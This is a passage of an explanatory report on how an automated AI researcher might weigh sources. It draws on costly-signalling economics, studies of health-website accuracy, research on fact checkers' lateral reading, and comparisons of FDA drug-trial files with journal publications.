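# Costly engagement as a sign of reliable sources for automated researchers

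## What makes a signal costly, and what it can tell a reader

An automated researcher is an AI system that searches for sources, weighs them and writes up conclusions with little human help. Its sources often contradict one another, so it must decide which to believe. It could judge them by surface features, which are visible parts of a page that the author can easily change, such as the design, the tone or an official-looking logo. Another proposal is to consider what the author risked or went through to make the claim. Filing a report with a regulator, testifying under oath and signing an article all take time or effort, or expose the person making the claim to loss if it is false. "Costly engagement" is a convenient label for these acts, not an established term. The ideas behind it come mostly from economics and evolutionary biology, where they are usually called costly signalling.

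Suppose a company that makes electric heaters claims that its new model ran for 10,000 hours without overheating. The claim appears in identical words on an unsigned web page, in a trade magazine article signed by one of the company's engineers, and in a filing with the product-safety regulator. Most readers would trust the filing most and the web page least. That is probably the right order, but there are several different possible reasons for it. The filing took more work, and a false statement in it could bring a fine. Somebody at the regulator may check the test data for problems, and the rules may oblige the company to hand over the tests that went badly as well. The engineer's article has only her reputation behind it, which may be worth a lot or very little.

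### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it affects people's payoffs only through how listeners respond to it. The heater company's web page comes close to this. *Costly displays in a digital world* (2024), an article in *Social Epistemology*, claims that "the internet makes talk cheap, and cheap talk can't be trusted". This is too strong as a general rule, for a reason that *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates with a hypothetical job applicant.

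Sally applies to a firm called Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding job and cannot observe her ability. In the first version, an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and be bored by the other, while a less able Sally would find the demanding job stressful and the other manageable. Rayco can simply ask whether she is able, and she has no reason to lie because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too. In the second version, she can claim to be able just as easily, but the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. Both kinds of Sally now say they are able, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

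In most real cases, the speaker's and listener's interests only partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses such a case, in which the speaker knows more than the listener. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, Sally would like Rayco to think she is a little better than she is. Rayco can't rely on a precise claim from her, because she would slightly inflate any figure she gave, but a vague claim can still be credible. If Rayco will only believe that she falls into one of a few broad bands, claiming the next band up may exaggerate more than is in her interest, so she reports the right one. Such talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

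So a source can be free to produce and still be trustworthy. A hobbyist who explains how to bleed a radiator gains nothing by misleading anyone. The heater company is in the same position as the second Sally, because it wants readers to think the heater is safe whether or not it is.

### Spence's job market

Where interests conflict like this, costs can make signals informative again. Spence (1973) built the standard model in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer faces two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the firm and the other worth 2, and cannot tell them apart before hiring. Anyone can acquire education, which does not raise productivity in this model. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and strain as well as money.

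Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After the cost of education, a more productive worker who studies gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, while a less productive worker who studies gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Since either could get 1 without studying, only the more productive workers gain by it, and when the employer later learns how good its recruits are, the results support its pay policy. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups in this way. At 0.8, the less productive would study too, for a net 1.2, so education would no longer separate the groups, and above 2 neither group would study.

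The signal sorts workers because it costs the two groups different amounts, not because it is expensive. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes it much more expensive but doesn't improve the sorting. Spence shows that if education cost *y* for everybody, it could never convey any information in this market, yet everybody might still buy it. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and the employer is sure that workers without the credential are worth 1 and expects workers with it to be worth the average, 1.5. Then any credential costing less than 0.5 is worth having, so all the workers get it and the employer can't use it to tell them apart. The same would be true of an expensive report that every firm in an industry files whether or not its products are safe.

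The cost difference also has to correlate with the quality the reader cares about. Spence notes that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs and not for others. By the same reasoning, a long submission with hundreds of references may distinguish organisations with staff from those without, without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Biologists reached a similar view by studying animals. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that the difference between a liar's costs and an honest signaller's costs keeps signals honest, and that the honest signaller's costs may be zero. Lachmann, Szamado and Bergstrom constructed examples of this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. In one of their models, as Fraser describes it, an animal can advertise its true quality at no cost, but any exaggeration kills it, so every signal is both cost-free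 and reliable. Likewise, a heater company with good test results might find its filing almost effortless, and that would be no reason for a reader to trust it less.

### Four things that "costly" runs together

Effort cost is the work that goes into making a claim, whether or not the claim is true, such as the hours needed to write a submission. It helps a reader only when lying takes more work than telling the truth. Sometimes it does, because a company that ran the tests can copy out the results, while one that did not has to invent a consistent set of data. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, counts the time a manager spends falsifying accounts as a cost of lying, separate from any penalty that follows an audit. But if a true submission and a false one take the same number of hours, a reader can infer from the effort only that someone wanted the claim to be believed.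 Effort costs also fall sharply when software can do the writing.

Penalties for falsehood, such as a fine, a prison term or a lost reputation, fall only on people who make false claims and get caught. They look promising as a guide to belief because they separate the honest from the dishonest, but somebody has to impose them. Fraser reports that Lachmann and colleagues predicted that signals would rely on punishment where the receiver can soon verify them, and on built-in costs where the truth comes out only much later. Fraser doubts that signals in nature follow this pattern so neatly. Parents can't easily verify their nestlings' hunger, for instance, yet the risk that a predator will hear the nestlings seems to keep their begging calls honest. Still, the reasoning has some force for a claim about how a heater will behave in its tenth winter, when the company may no longer exist.

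A cost for lying does not necessarily make speakers truthful. In Kartik's model, a speaker who bears such a cost nearly always exaggerates anyway. The listener expects this and discounts the claim, so a speaker who told the literal truth would look worse than he is. The highest claims are the least informative, because speakers of differing quality all make them. Raising the cost of lying reduces the exaggeration. Kartik's real-world example is stock analysts whose firms also do underwriting business with the companies they review. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, even though they are rewarded for accuracy through pay and reputation.

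A hostile check is an examination by someone with a reason to find the claim false, such as a regulator's statistician or opposing counsel. It makes a penalty more likely but is not itself a cost. It can also remove a false claim, or attach an objection to it, before readers see it. A statement can carry a heavy penalty if false and still never undergo a hostile check, as with many sworn statements.

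Compulsory disclosure can prevent selective publication, which penalties for falsehood cannot. A company that runs ten trials and publishes only the two good ones has written nothing false. In theory, companies would disclose everything without compulsion, but only if readers knew there was something to publish. The well-known argument for this concerns what Kartik calls games of verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie. The firm with the best results publishes them. Readers then assume that the silent firms have something worse, so the next best publishes to escape that suspicion, and so on down to the worst. But a reader who has never heard of the company's other eight trials will draw no conclusion from their absence. A rule that the company must disclose all ten does not depend on what readers know.

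*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) divides costly signals between states differently, into sunk costs, tied hands, installment costs and reducible costs. In Quek's experiments, each mechanism could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. But credibility depends on what the audience believes, and it is more useful for an automated researcher to know whether the claims were true.

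### When a penalty deters a lie

The condition is short enough to derive here. Let *G* be what a company gains from a false claim, *L* what it loses if someone exposes the claim, and *p* the chance of exposure. If the company keeps the gain either way, lying brings it *G* − *pL* on average. A company that cares only about the average will refrain when

*G* < *p* × *L*.

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) start with certain punishment, where a person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the fine. They trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its formal version to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. When punishment is uncertain, the loss counts only in proportion to its probability.

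Suppose the false claim about overheating is worth 100,000 to the heater company, and exposure would cost it 600,000. If the regulator catches one false claim in three, the expected loss is 200,000, which is more than the company gains by lying. If it catches only one in ten, the expected loss falls to 60,000 and the company comes out 40,000 ahead on average. The break-even point is one in six. Taking the gain away from companies that get caught lowers that only to one in seven, so a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would still profit on average.

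The statute and the maximum fine are the same in both cases, so a reader who looks up the penalty learns *L* but not *p*, which is usually much harder to find out. The stated *L* can also overstate what an offender stands to lose. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and point out that deterrence falls short when the offender owns too little. A shell company with 50,000 in the bank cannot lose 600,000, so in this example it would lie even if exposure were certain.

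The inequality also covers only lies, and many false claims are honest mistakes. A company that sincerely believes its heater is safe does not weigh *G* against *pL*. How a penalty affects mistakes depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever its product does harm, so it has a reason to test harder before making a claim. Under a fault-based rule, it pays only if it also failed to meet some standard of care.

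### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much finding a claim in a filing should change a reader's confidence in it. The ratio is how many times more often a signal accompanies true claims than false ones. A signal with a ratio of 1 gives the reader no reason to change that confidence.

Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are true, and that 60% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones appear in regulatory filings. A true claim is then four times as likely as a false one to appear in a filing (60/15 = 4). The filings contain 300 of the 500 true claims and 75 of the 500 false ones, so a filed claim is 80% likely to be true (300/375), up from 50% for a claim picked at random. Absence from the filings is also evidence, because only 200 of the 625 unfiled claims, or 32%, are true.

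The reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the claim is true, and the filing raises them fourfold, to 4 to 1. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one claim in five were true, the same filing would raise the odds from 1 to 4 up to even, and a filed claim would be as likely to be false as true.

Spence's two outcomes are the ends of this scale. When only able people buy education, the ratio is infinite, and when everybody buys it, the ratio is 1, however much they spent. Deterrence raises the ratio by reducing the share of false claims that get into filings. If better auditing cut that share from 15% to 5%, the ratio would rise to 12 and a filed claim would be about 92% likely to be true. Imitation lowers the ratio as more people who make false claims learn to produce the signal.

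A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios for separate signals only when the signals are independent, given whether the claim is true. If the engineer's article took its figures from the filing, a reader who has seen the filing learns almost nothing more from the article.

### Costly signals online

*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) applies costly signalling to the internet, especially social media. It distinguishes the cost of producing a signal from the cost of sending a dishonest one. A peacock's tail has the first kind of cost, because the bird has to grow it and carry it around. An example of the second is the badge that signals some sparrows' ability to win fights, since other birds harass or attack a sparrow whose badge is misleading. Among people, the punishment is mostly damage to reputation, which gossip spreads well beyond those who witnessed the lie. Marsili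 adds that such a cost works as a deterrent only if it is high enough to offset the benefits of deceiving, which is the condition in the inequality above.

Much of the rest of the chapter describes how the internet changes the terms of that inequality. Reposting takes one click and lets people deny that they endorsed anything, so they lose less if exposed. Anonymous authors have no reputation to damage. An operator can also spread the risk over many sites, so that if readers stop trusting one, the others can continue; Marsili cites a network of more than 400 run by one man, Mike Adams. The volume of material online makes exposure less likely. Counts of likes and followers raise the gain from posting something striking and false, though Marsili concedes that this is largely conjecture. The inequality doesn't apply to machine-written text at all, because a bot has no reputation to lose, even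 if the company that built it does.

However, a false post that reaches thousands of people can be riskier for its author than a rumour told to a friend, because it meets more scrutiny and stays searchable for years. After the riot at the US Capitol in 2021, Twitter searched its records for accounts with a history of spreading misinformation and removed 70,000 of them. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, although researchers could not fully separate the effect of the removals from that of the riot itself. But reach does not discourage falsehoods that the audience wants to hear. Someone who posts "proof" that the earth is flat to a group of flat-earthers gains reputation among them.

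Wikipedia is an awkward case for ranking sources by what their authors stand to lose. Its contributors are largely anonymous or pseudonymous, yet Marsili still considers it reliable, crediting strong community oversight and incentives for reliable contributions. In this report's terms, contributors face few penalties but a lot of checking, some of it hostile.

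## Which website features go with accuracy, and what fact checkers do instead

Most people judge a website without thinking about penalties or checking. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked 2,684 people to assess the credibility of two live sites on a similar topic, drawn from a pool of 100 sites in ten categories, such as health, finance and news. They sorted the participants' 2,440 written comments by the features mentioned. Visual design came up most often, in 46.1% of comments. The organisation of the site's information came up in 28.5%, the accuracy of that information in 14.3%, and the identity of the site's operator in 8.8%. Nobody mentioned whether a site corrected its mistakes.

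People may not know what makes them trust a site. In a poll of 1,500 American internet users earlier that year, respondents called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, yet fewer than 1% of the comments mentioned one. The comments are also imperfect evidence, because someone can write about a site's layout but trust it for another reason. Experts seem to judge sites differently. In a parallel study, eight health specialists and seven finance specialists assessed the same health and finance sites and cared much less about appearance and more about the quality of the information.

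The habit persisted in a 2019 survey of 3,446 American high-school students, described in *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021). When judging online material, the students relied overwhelmingly on a site's appearance, web address, links and "About" page. Just over half of them accepted a Facebook video as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, though they could have found with a quick search that the footage came from Russia.

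Fogg and colleagues measured whether people found a site believable, not whether it was accurate. The well-designed sites may also have been more accurate, since a hospital can usually pay for a better designer than a crank can, but testing this requires scoring the sites for correctness.

### Health websites scored against medical guidelines

Health information is useful for studying which website features go with accuracy because researchers can check sites against published treatment guidelines. A researcher turns a guideline into a list of statements, counts how many each site states correctly, and looks for features that the high-scoring sites share.

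Griffiths and Christensen (2000), in *Quality of web based information on treatment of depression*, rated the content of 21 popular sites about depression. The average site scored 4.7 out of 43 and the best scored 13. They also scored each site's accountability, a standard measure of whether a site identifies its authors, owners, sources and dates. Accountability did not correlate with any of their three measures of content quality, although with so few sites only a correlation above about 0.43 would have been statistically significant. Content was better on organisations' sites than on individuals' sites, and better on sites with an editorial board than on those without.

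Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, used a larger sample of 100 pages about treating fever in children at home. They checked each page against a list drawn from authoritative medical sources, divided the pages into more and less accurate ones, and tested indicators that published guides recommended to readers. Only three correlated with accuracy: an organisation's domain (presumably an address ending in .org), a copyright notice, and the HONcode logo, which certified that a site followed a code of conduct for medical publishing. Having a named author, an author with medical credentials, no advertising, or up-to-date information did not correlate with accuracy.

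So a doctor's name gave readers of these pages no detectable help, but the test was fairly coarse. If half of 100 pages are accurate and half carry some feature, the feature has to appear on about 60% of the accurate pages and 40% of the inaccurate ones for a standard significance test to detect the difference. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a credentialled author could still have been a weak sign of accuracy. There is also reason to expect little from this indicator, because a name and a medical degree take the same few seconds to type whether the page's advice is good or bad. A doctor who could lose a licence over the page would have more reason to be accurate, but the indicator did not distinguish such doctors from the rest.

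Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, examined 121 sites on five topics, including ankle sprains and emergency contraception. They recorded whether each site gave the source of its information, gave a date, and graded its evidence by strength. Each feature correlated slightly or at most moderately with accuracy, which they measured as the share of guideline statements that a site covered.

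The source feature could not have done much better, because 113 of the 121 sites had it. At best, all eight sites without a source would be among the 50 that covered less than a third of the guideline statements. The feature would then appear on all 71 of the better sites and 42 of the 50 worst, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Seeing a source would raise the chance that a site was one of the better ones from 59% to 63%. Looking for a source helps little when nearly every site gives one, though the advice may have been useful when few did.

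Some features did better. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (2005), Griffiths and Christensen again studied websites about depression, this time 24 of them. They randomly picked three from a web directory at each PageRank value from 0 to 7. PageRank is Google's measure of how many other pages link to a site and how important those pages are. Two health professionals scored the sites' content against 20 guideline statements.

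| Feature | Sites with it | Average score with it | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial board | 6 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Health professional involved | 9 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Disclaimer | 10 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Privacy policy | 9 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Organisation as owner | 11 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Promotion of products or services | 10 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

All of these differences except the one for promotion were statistically significant, though Griffiths and Christensen warn that some of their many comparisons were probably significant by chance. PageRank also correlated moderately with content quality (0.59). Fallis and Frické had also tested incoming links, counting more than 1,000 linking sites as "many", but links were not among the three indicators that went with accuracy in their sample.

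The disclaimer row is the most instructive. A disclaimer is typically a sentence saying that the site is no substitute for medical advice, and anyone can add one in a minute. Yet the gap between sites with and without one was 5.8 points, the same as for the involvement of a health professional, probably because the organisations with doctors on their staff also had lawyers. A feature that is easy to add can therefore be informative as long as nobody has a reason to fake it. In 2003, when Griffiths and Christensen captured the sites, hardly anyone would have added a disclaimer to make a bad page look accurate.

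The finding about health professionals seems to conflict with the fever study, but the two studies measured different things. When a professional helps run a site, somebody competent may read the pages before they go up, which a name and a degree on a page don't guarantee. The depression sample is also too small to separate the effect of the professional from that of the editorial board or the organisation behind both.

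Three people with a history of depression and no professional training also rated the sites, and the sites they found attractive scored no better against the guidelines. They did better with DISCERN, a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether a publication describes the benefits and risks of each treatment. Their DISCERN ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the guideline scores, compared with 0.80 for two health professionals. But DISCERN requires raters to read the site and answer 15 questions about it, and the question about dates was of almost no use to the untrained raters (0.18).

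Later studies have mixed results. Zermatten and colleagues (2010), in *Quality of Web-based information on depression*, again found better content on sites with the HONcode label, as well as on sites with certain affiliations and sites with high scores on a short version of DISCERN. Unlike a reference list, the label was awarded by an outside body, the Health on the Net Foundation. Few consumers have heard of it, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* (2024). But Bernstam and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the commonly cited quality criteria were not effective at identifying inaccurate pages about breast cancer. Our Bodies Ourselves summarised their study for the public in *Quality of breast cancer information*, but still advised readers to be sceptical of pages without authorship, credentials, sources and dates, which are mostly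 the same criteria.

The breast cancer study may disagree with some of the others because it looked for false statements, while most guideline scores measure coverage. A page that correctly explains only one treatment gets a low score, while a long page that covers everything can get a high one even if it includes a dangerous falsehood. This favours organisations with the staff to write long pages. It is safer to conclude that sites with an editorial board or an organisational owner tended to have more thorough content than that either feature protected readers from false claims.

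### What the fact checkers did

Readers can judge a web page by checking its features or by leaving it to look elsewhere. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate websites: ten fact checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, ten historians with doctorates and college posts, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford. In Stanford News (2017), Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample", because he and McGrew had chosen people they expected to be good at the task. The sites were live, and participants could click on anything, open new tabs and search the web. They explained their reasoning aloud while software recorded the screen.

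In one task, participants had up to five minutes on each of two sites with articles about bullying in schools. One was the site of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members and a leading journal. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article had an official-looking logo, an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name. Its author advised schools against programmes that focus on the characteristics of particular pupils. Wineburg and McGrew contrast this advice with studies showing that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender pupils suffer more bullying than others.

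One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to a *Boston Globe* story and to reports by two civil rights groups. He returned to the article after 80 seconds and noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out", which he took to refer to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew call the method lateral reading, because the checkers opened a row of tabs across the browser instead of reading down the page. All ten checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable.

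The historians mostly read down the page. Seven of the ten commented on the references, and several trusted the article more because of the journal titles. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, and the others were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and a legal advocacy group. One historian thought the article fairly reliable partly because an expert had written it. A doctor had signed it, so this was another case where a named author with credentials did not help the reader. Five historians would not say clearly which site was better. Of the students, 60% preferred the College's site. One student liked its bullet points, section headings and lack of banner advertisements.

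Another task concerned minimumwage.com, where an article about Denmark warned that higher wages would raise American food prices and eliminate jobs. The site's "About" page described it as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which it said sponsored nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute, but neither website disclosed this.

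One checker looked at the article for six seconds, read the "About" pages and called the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful". She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened its entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. She learned there that the institute was a front group, and that a *New York Times* reporter had visited it and seen no evidence of an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text to confirm the quotation. This took her a little over two minutes.

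Leaving the page is not enough if the reader searches badly. One historian typed the site's name with a space in the middle and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added the word "conservative", got similar results, and went back to reading the article. Four in five students spent none of the first five minutes finding out who was behind the site, and one spent two minutes using its interactive map.

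In the remaining task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit that cost more than a million dollars, in which nine Californian students successfully challenged the state's rules on job security for teachers. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The undergraduates were the fastest group on this task. One of them took Welch's name from a site that a teachers' union had built for the dispute and did not check another source. The fact checkers were slower because they read through the search results before clicking and then looked for confirmation.

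| Result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College's site: average score (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy's site: average score (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| minimumwage.com: average score before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who traced it to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
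| Average time to do so | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Lawsuit: average score for the answer and its sourcing (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The average times understate how long the slower groups took, because they exclude anyone who never left the College's page (two historians and nine students) or never found Berman.

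Wineburg and McGrew take these results as evidence against the checklists that schools and libraries hand out, some with as many as 30 questions. A popular one is the CRAAP test, which covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The Employment Policies Institute had a .org address, a reassuring "About" page and charitable status, so a student checking for these features would have found them. No fact checker in the study used a checklist. Frické and Fallis, in *Indicators of accuracy for answers to ready reference questions on the internet*, make the more basic point that a checklist can work only if its items indicate accuracy, and the health studies suggest that many of them don't.

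### How far these results go

The groups were small. Four of the 20 fact checkers and historians failed to trace minimumwage.com to Berman, all of them historians. If the two groups had been equally good at the task, that split would have occurred about 4% of the time. The difference between fact checkers and students is much harder to attribute to chance. Wineburg and McGrew accept that a larger sample might have produced different results. They describe only three of their six tasks in detail and say the others gave broadly consistent findings.

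The choice of sites probably matters more. Two of the tasks used organisations whose websites looked more neutral than the organisations were. Surface features fail on such sites, but they would do better on a random sample of websites. In the fever study, an organisation's domain was associated with accuracy, even though the .org addresses of the College and the institute misled people in these tasks. The tasks show that surface features can fool intelligent readers, but not how often this happens across the web.

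The comparison also confounds the method with the people who used it, because nobody assigned participants to read one way or the other. Fact checkers knew which outlets lean left or right and how search engines order their results, so they might have beaten the historians by any method. Two of the ten historians also left the pages quickly and searched elsewhere, and both evaluated the sites skillfully, which is some evidence that the method itself helps.

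In *Amer Coll Peds criticism of Stanford study* (2023), the American College of Pediatricians objects that the two groups who scrutinised the text reached very different conclusions from the one group that ignored it and looked for opinions on the internet. The College also accuses Wineburg and McGrew of bias and notes that their working paper had not been peer reviewed. The point about peer review no longer applies to the later version, McGrew and Wineburg (2019), *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, which was published in the journal *Teachers College Record*.

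The complaint about the text is partly right. Participants who called the two organisations equally trustworthy scored zero, so the scoring assumed that one was more trustworthy and did not test whether anyone could tell which statements about bullying were true. The minimum wage task has the same gap, since participants earned full marks by naming the public relations firm, even though a lobbyist's article can be correct about the price of a hamburger in Denmark. However, "scrutinised" overstates what the historians and students did with the College's article. They mostly commented on its references, layout and tone, and seldom considered whether its advice would reduce bullying. The checker who looked up the College first got more out of the text when he returned to it.

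Even in the lawsuit task, which had a factual answer, scores depended partly on sources. The student who relied on the union's site had the right name, but participants got full marks only if they found Welch in at least one source with well-established credentials, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, and confirmed it in another. That is a sensible standard for research, but the value of reputable sources is partly built into the scores, so they can't be evidence for it.

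### Teaching students to read laterally

If fact checkers do well at least partly because of their method, other people should improve when they learn it. Breakstone and colleagues tested this with 87 students in an online nutrition course at an American state university. The students worked through four one-hour modules with videos, exercises and demonstrations. Before and after the modules, they took tests about social and political websites, a different subject from the modules. The two sections of the course took the two versions of the test in opposite orders.

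The average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. Judging by the reported test statistic, the gain was about 1.25 times the standard deviation of individual students' gains, which is large. In one question, students judged a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. A search would have revealed funding from fossil fuel companies. Three students left the site to look for other sources before the course, and 67 did afterwards. The number who trusted a .org address fell from 23 to 7, and the number who judged the site by its appearance fell from 14 to 4.

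The students learned to search more reliably than to judge what they found. Of the 67 who left the site, 36 correctly questioned its credibility. The other 31 concluded that it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain the rise in lateral reading from three students to 67.

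*Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared students who were taught lateral reading with a control group. Four instructors at a large urban university each taught the same first-year civics course in two forms. In one, 136 students spent six class sessions on lateral reading and had three online assignments about it, while in the other, 94 students got the usual lessons. Several weeks after the first lessons, the students who had studied lateral reading were more likely than the others to use it and to judge a source correctly. Better teachers are unlikely to explain the result, because the same instructors taught both forms.

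Not every student responded to the course. Those who attempted more of the assignments tended to do better, which may reflect motivation as much as practice. The course encouraged students to look up sources on Wikipedia, and afterwards they reported using it more than the control group did, without trusting it significantly more. It is unclear whether the habit lasts, since the final test came in week 10 of the same semester. Brodsky and colleagues also mention an earlier pilot in which college students made modest gains over a control group after a much shorter curriculum. Researchers have since tried the method in schools, as in Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), *A District-Wide Field Study in High School Government Classes*.

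Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that the method itself helps people work out who is behind a website. Their weakness, which the original study shares, is that they test how well students judge the trustworthiness of sources, and students can get better at that without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

### The records behind the checkers' judgements

Lateral reading sometimes resembles asking what a source risked, but the two are different. In the searches that Wineburg and McGrew describe step by step, the checkers relied on Wikipedia, SourceWatch, newspapers and public radio. None of them settled a question with a regulatory filing or sworn testimony. One checker added "court records" to her search about the lawsuit, saw a confusing mix of results and decided to look at press reports instead.

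The checkers mostly learned about a source's reputation and motive from these records. A reader who learns that a lobbying firm wrote an article knows something about what the firm would gain from a false claim, but little about how likely the firm is to be exposed or how much exposure would hurt it. Reputation is a broader guide, and Wineburg recommends it. In an interview with Hess, in *Are You Digitally Smarter Than a 5th Grader?*, he advised people unsure about medical information to go with authorities like the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. This is good advice for most questions, but it gives a reader no way to notice when the authority is wrong and a less reputable source is right.

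A reputation is better evidence when someone took effort or risk to establish it. The checker investigating minimumwage.com settled the matter with a detail from a reporter who had visited the institute in person and would have embarrassed his newspaper by inventing the visit. She found this hostile check through a wiki, SourceWatch. Following the wiki's citation to the radio story confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but the evidence was still one reporter's observation. A reader who counts the wiki, the radio story and the newspaper as three independent sources will be too confident.

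The organisations under investigation can also influence what a searcher finds. In the search about the lawsuit, the first three results belonged to the group Welch founded to support the case. The checker skipped them because she recognised the group as an interested party. Software that reads laterally would need the same knowledge, since it could otherwise open many pages that all contain the source's own material.

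The official markers in these tasks were poor guides to reliability. The Employment Policies Institute was a tax-exempt charity under American law, a status that is harder to get than a logo. But if front groups can get that status as easily as neutral research groups, readers can't use it to distinguish between them. The checker knew that tax-exempt status did not make an organisation disinterested.

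For the lawsuit task, one historian opened the Wikipedia entry, skipped the text and followed a reference to the original court brief, as his training had taught him to. He spent nearly three minutes scrolling through it and learned the plaintiffs' constitutional argument, but the brief did not mention Welch, and he never found the name. The checker who had given up on court records found the name in the text of the same Wikipedia entry in 50 seconds and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

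## Drug trials in the regulator's file and in the journal

A drug company often gives two accounts of the same clinical trial, one to the regulator when it applies to sell the drug and one to a medical journal. Because both accounts come from the same company, the source's reputation can't explain any differences between them. Drug trials are therefore a cleaner test of official filings than the fact checkers' searches, where the documents came from many different authors.

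### What the company gives the regulator

In the United States, the company files a new drug application (NDA) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The federal rule, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires reports of every investigation of the drug that the company sponsored. Even for controlled trials that it abandoned, the company must supply the protocol (the plan for the trial) and a brief description of the results. For the main trials, it must also supply data on each patient. The agency normally gets the individual record of anyone who dies during a trial or leaves it because of a side effect, including people taking a placebo.

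The FDA also sees the protocol before it sees the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that companies must register with the agency any trial they intend to use to support an application, and that the protocol must state exactly how they will collect and analyse the data. A company that measures patients' depression on four different scales, for example, must name in advance the one that will decide whether the trial succeeded, so it can't choose the scale that makes the drug look best after seeing the results.

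Agency statisticians then go through the data themselves. Under the FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005), they assess the integrity of the data, present their own findings beside the company's and explain any difference. They look for problems such as a main outcome that changed during the trial, and they must take account of well-run trials in which the drug showed no effect. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived FDA handbook, gives the example of a reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count and reruns the analysis on a different set. Slides from PharmaSUG (2023), a software users' group for the drug industry, describe an FDA unit that replicates companies' results for the statisticians. The agency's review is a hostile check in this report's sense, although the agency also meets applicants beforehand to discuss how they will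 present their data.

The regulator's file is more detailed about some trials than others. An older FDA guideline let companies describe the efficacy results of unsupportive trials more briefly, though they still had to report that those trials took place, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA clinical guideline on NDA statistical section allows brief reports*.

A journal gets much less information than a regulator. The company decides whether to submit a trial at all, and the editors and peer reviewers usually see a manuscript without the patient data. Reviewers don't always use public information, either. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which only 34% of reviewers had looked at the trial's registry entry. Giving reviewers the information may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies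 between study registrations and publications* mentions an experiment that sent registry information to peer reviewers and found no effect on these discrepancies.

### Seventy-four trials of older antidepressants

Turner, a former FDA medical reviewer, and his colleagues used the agency's files to find what the journals had left out. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team then searched databases and reference lists for an article about each trial. If they found none, they contacted the drug company, eventually by certified letter.

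The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo on the outcome named in the protocol. All but one of these appeared in a journal. The agency judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and only three were presented as unsuccessful. The journals therefore contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

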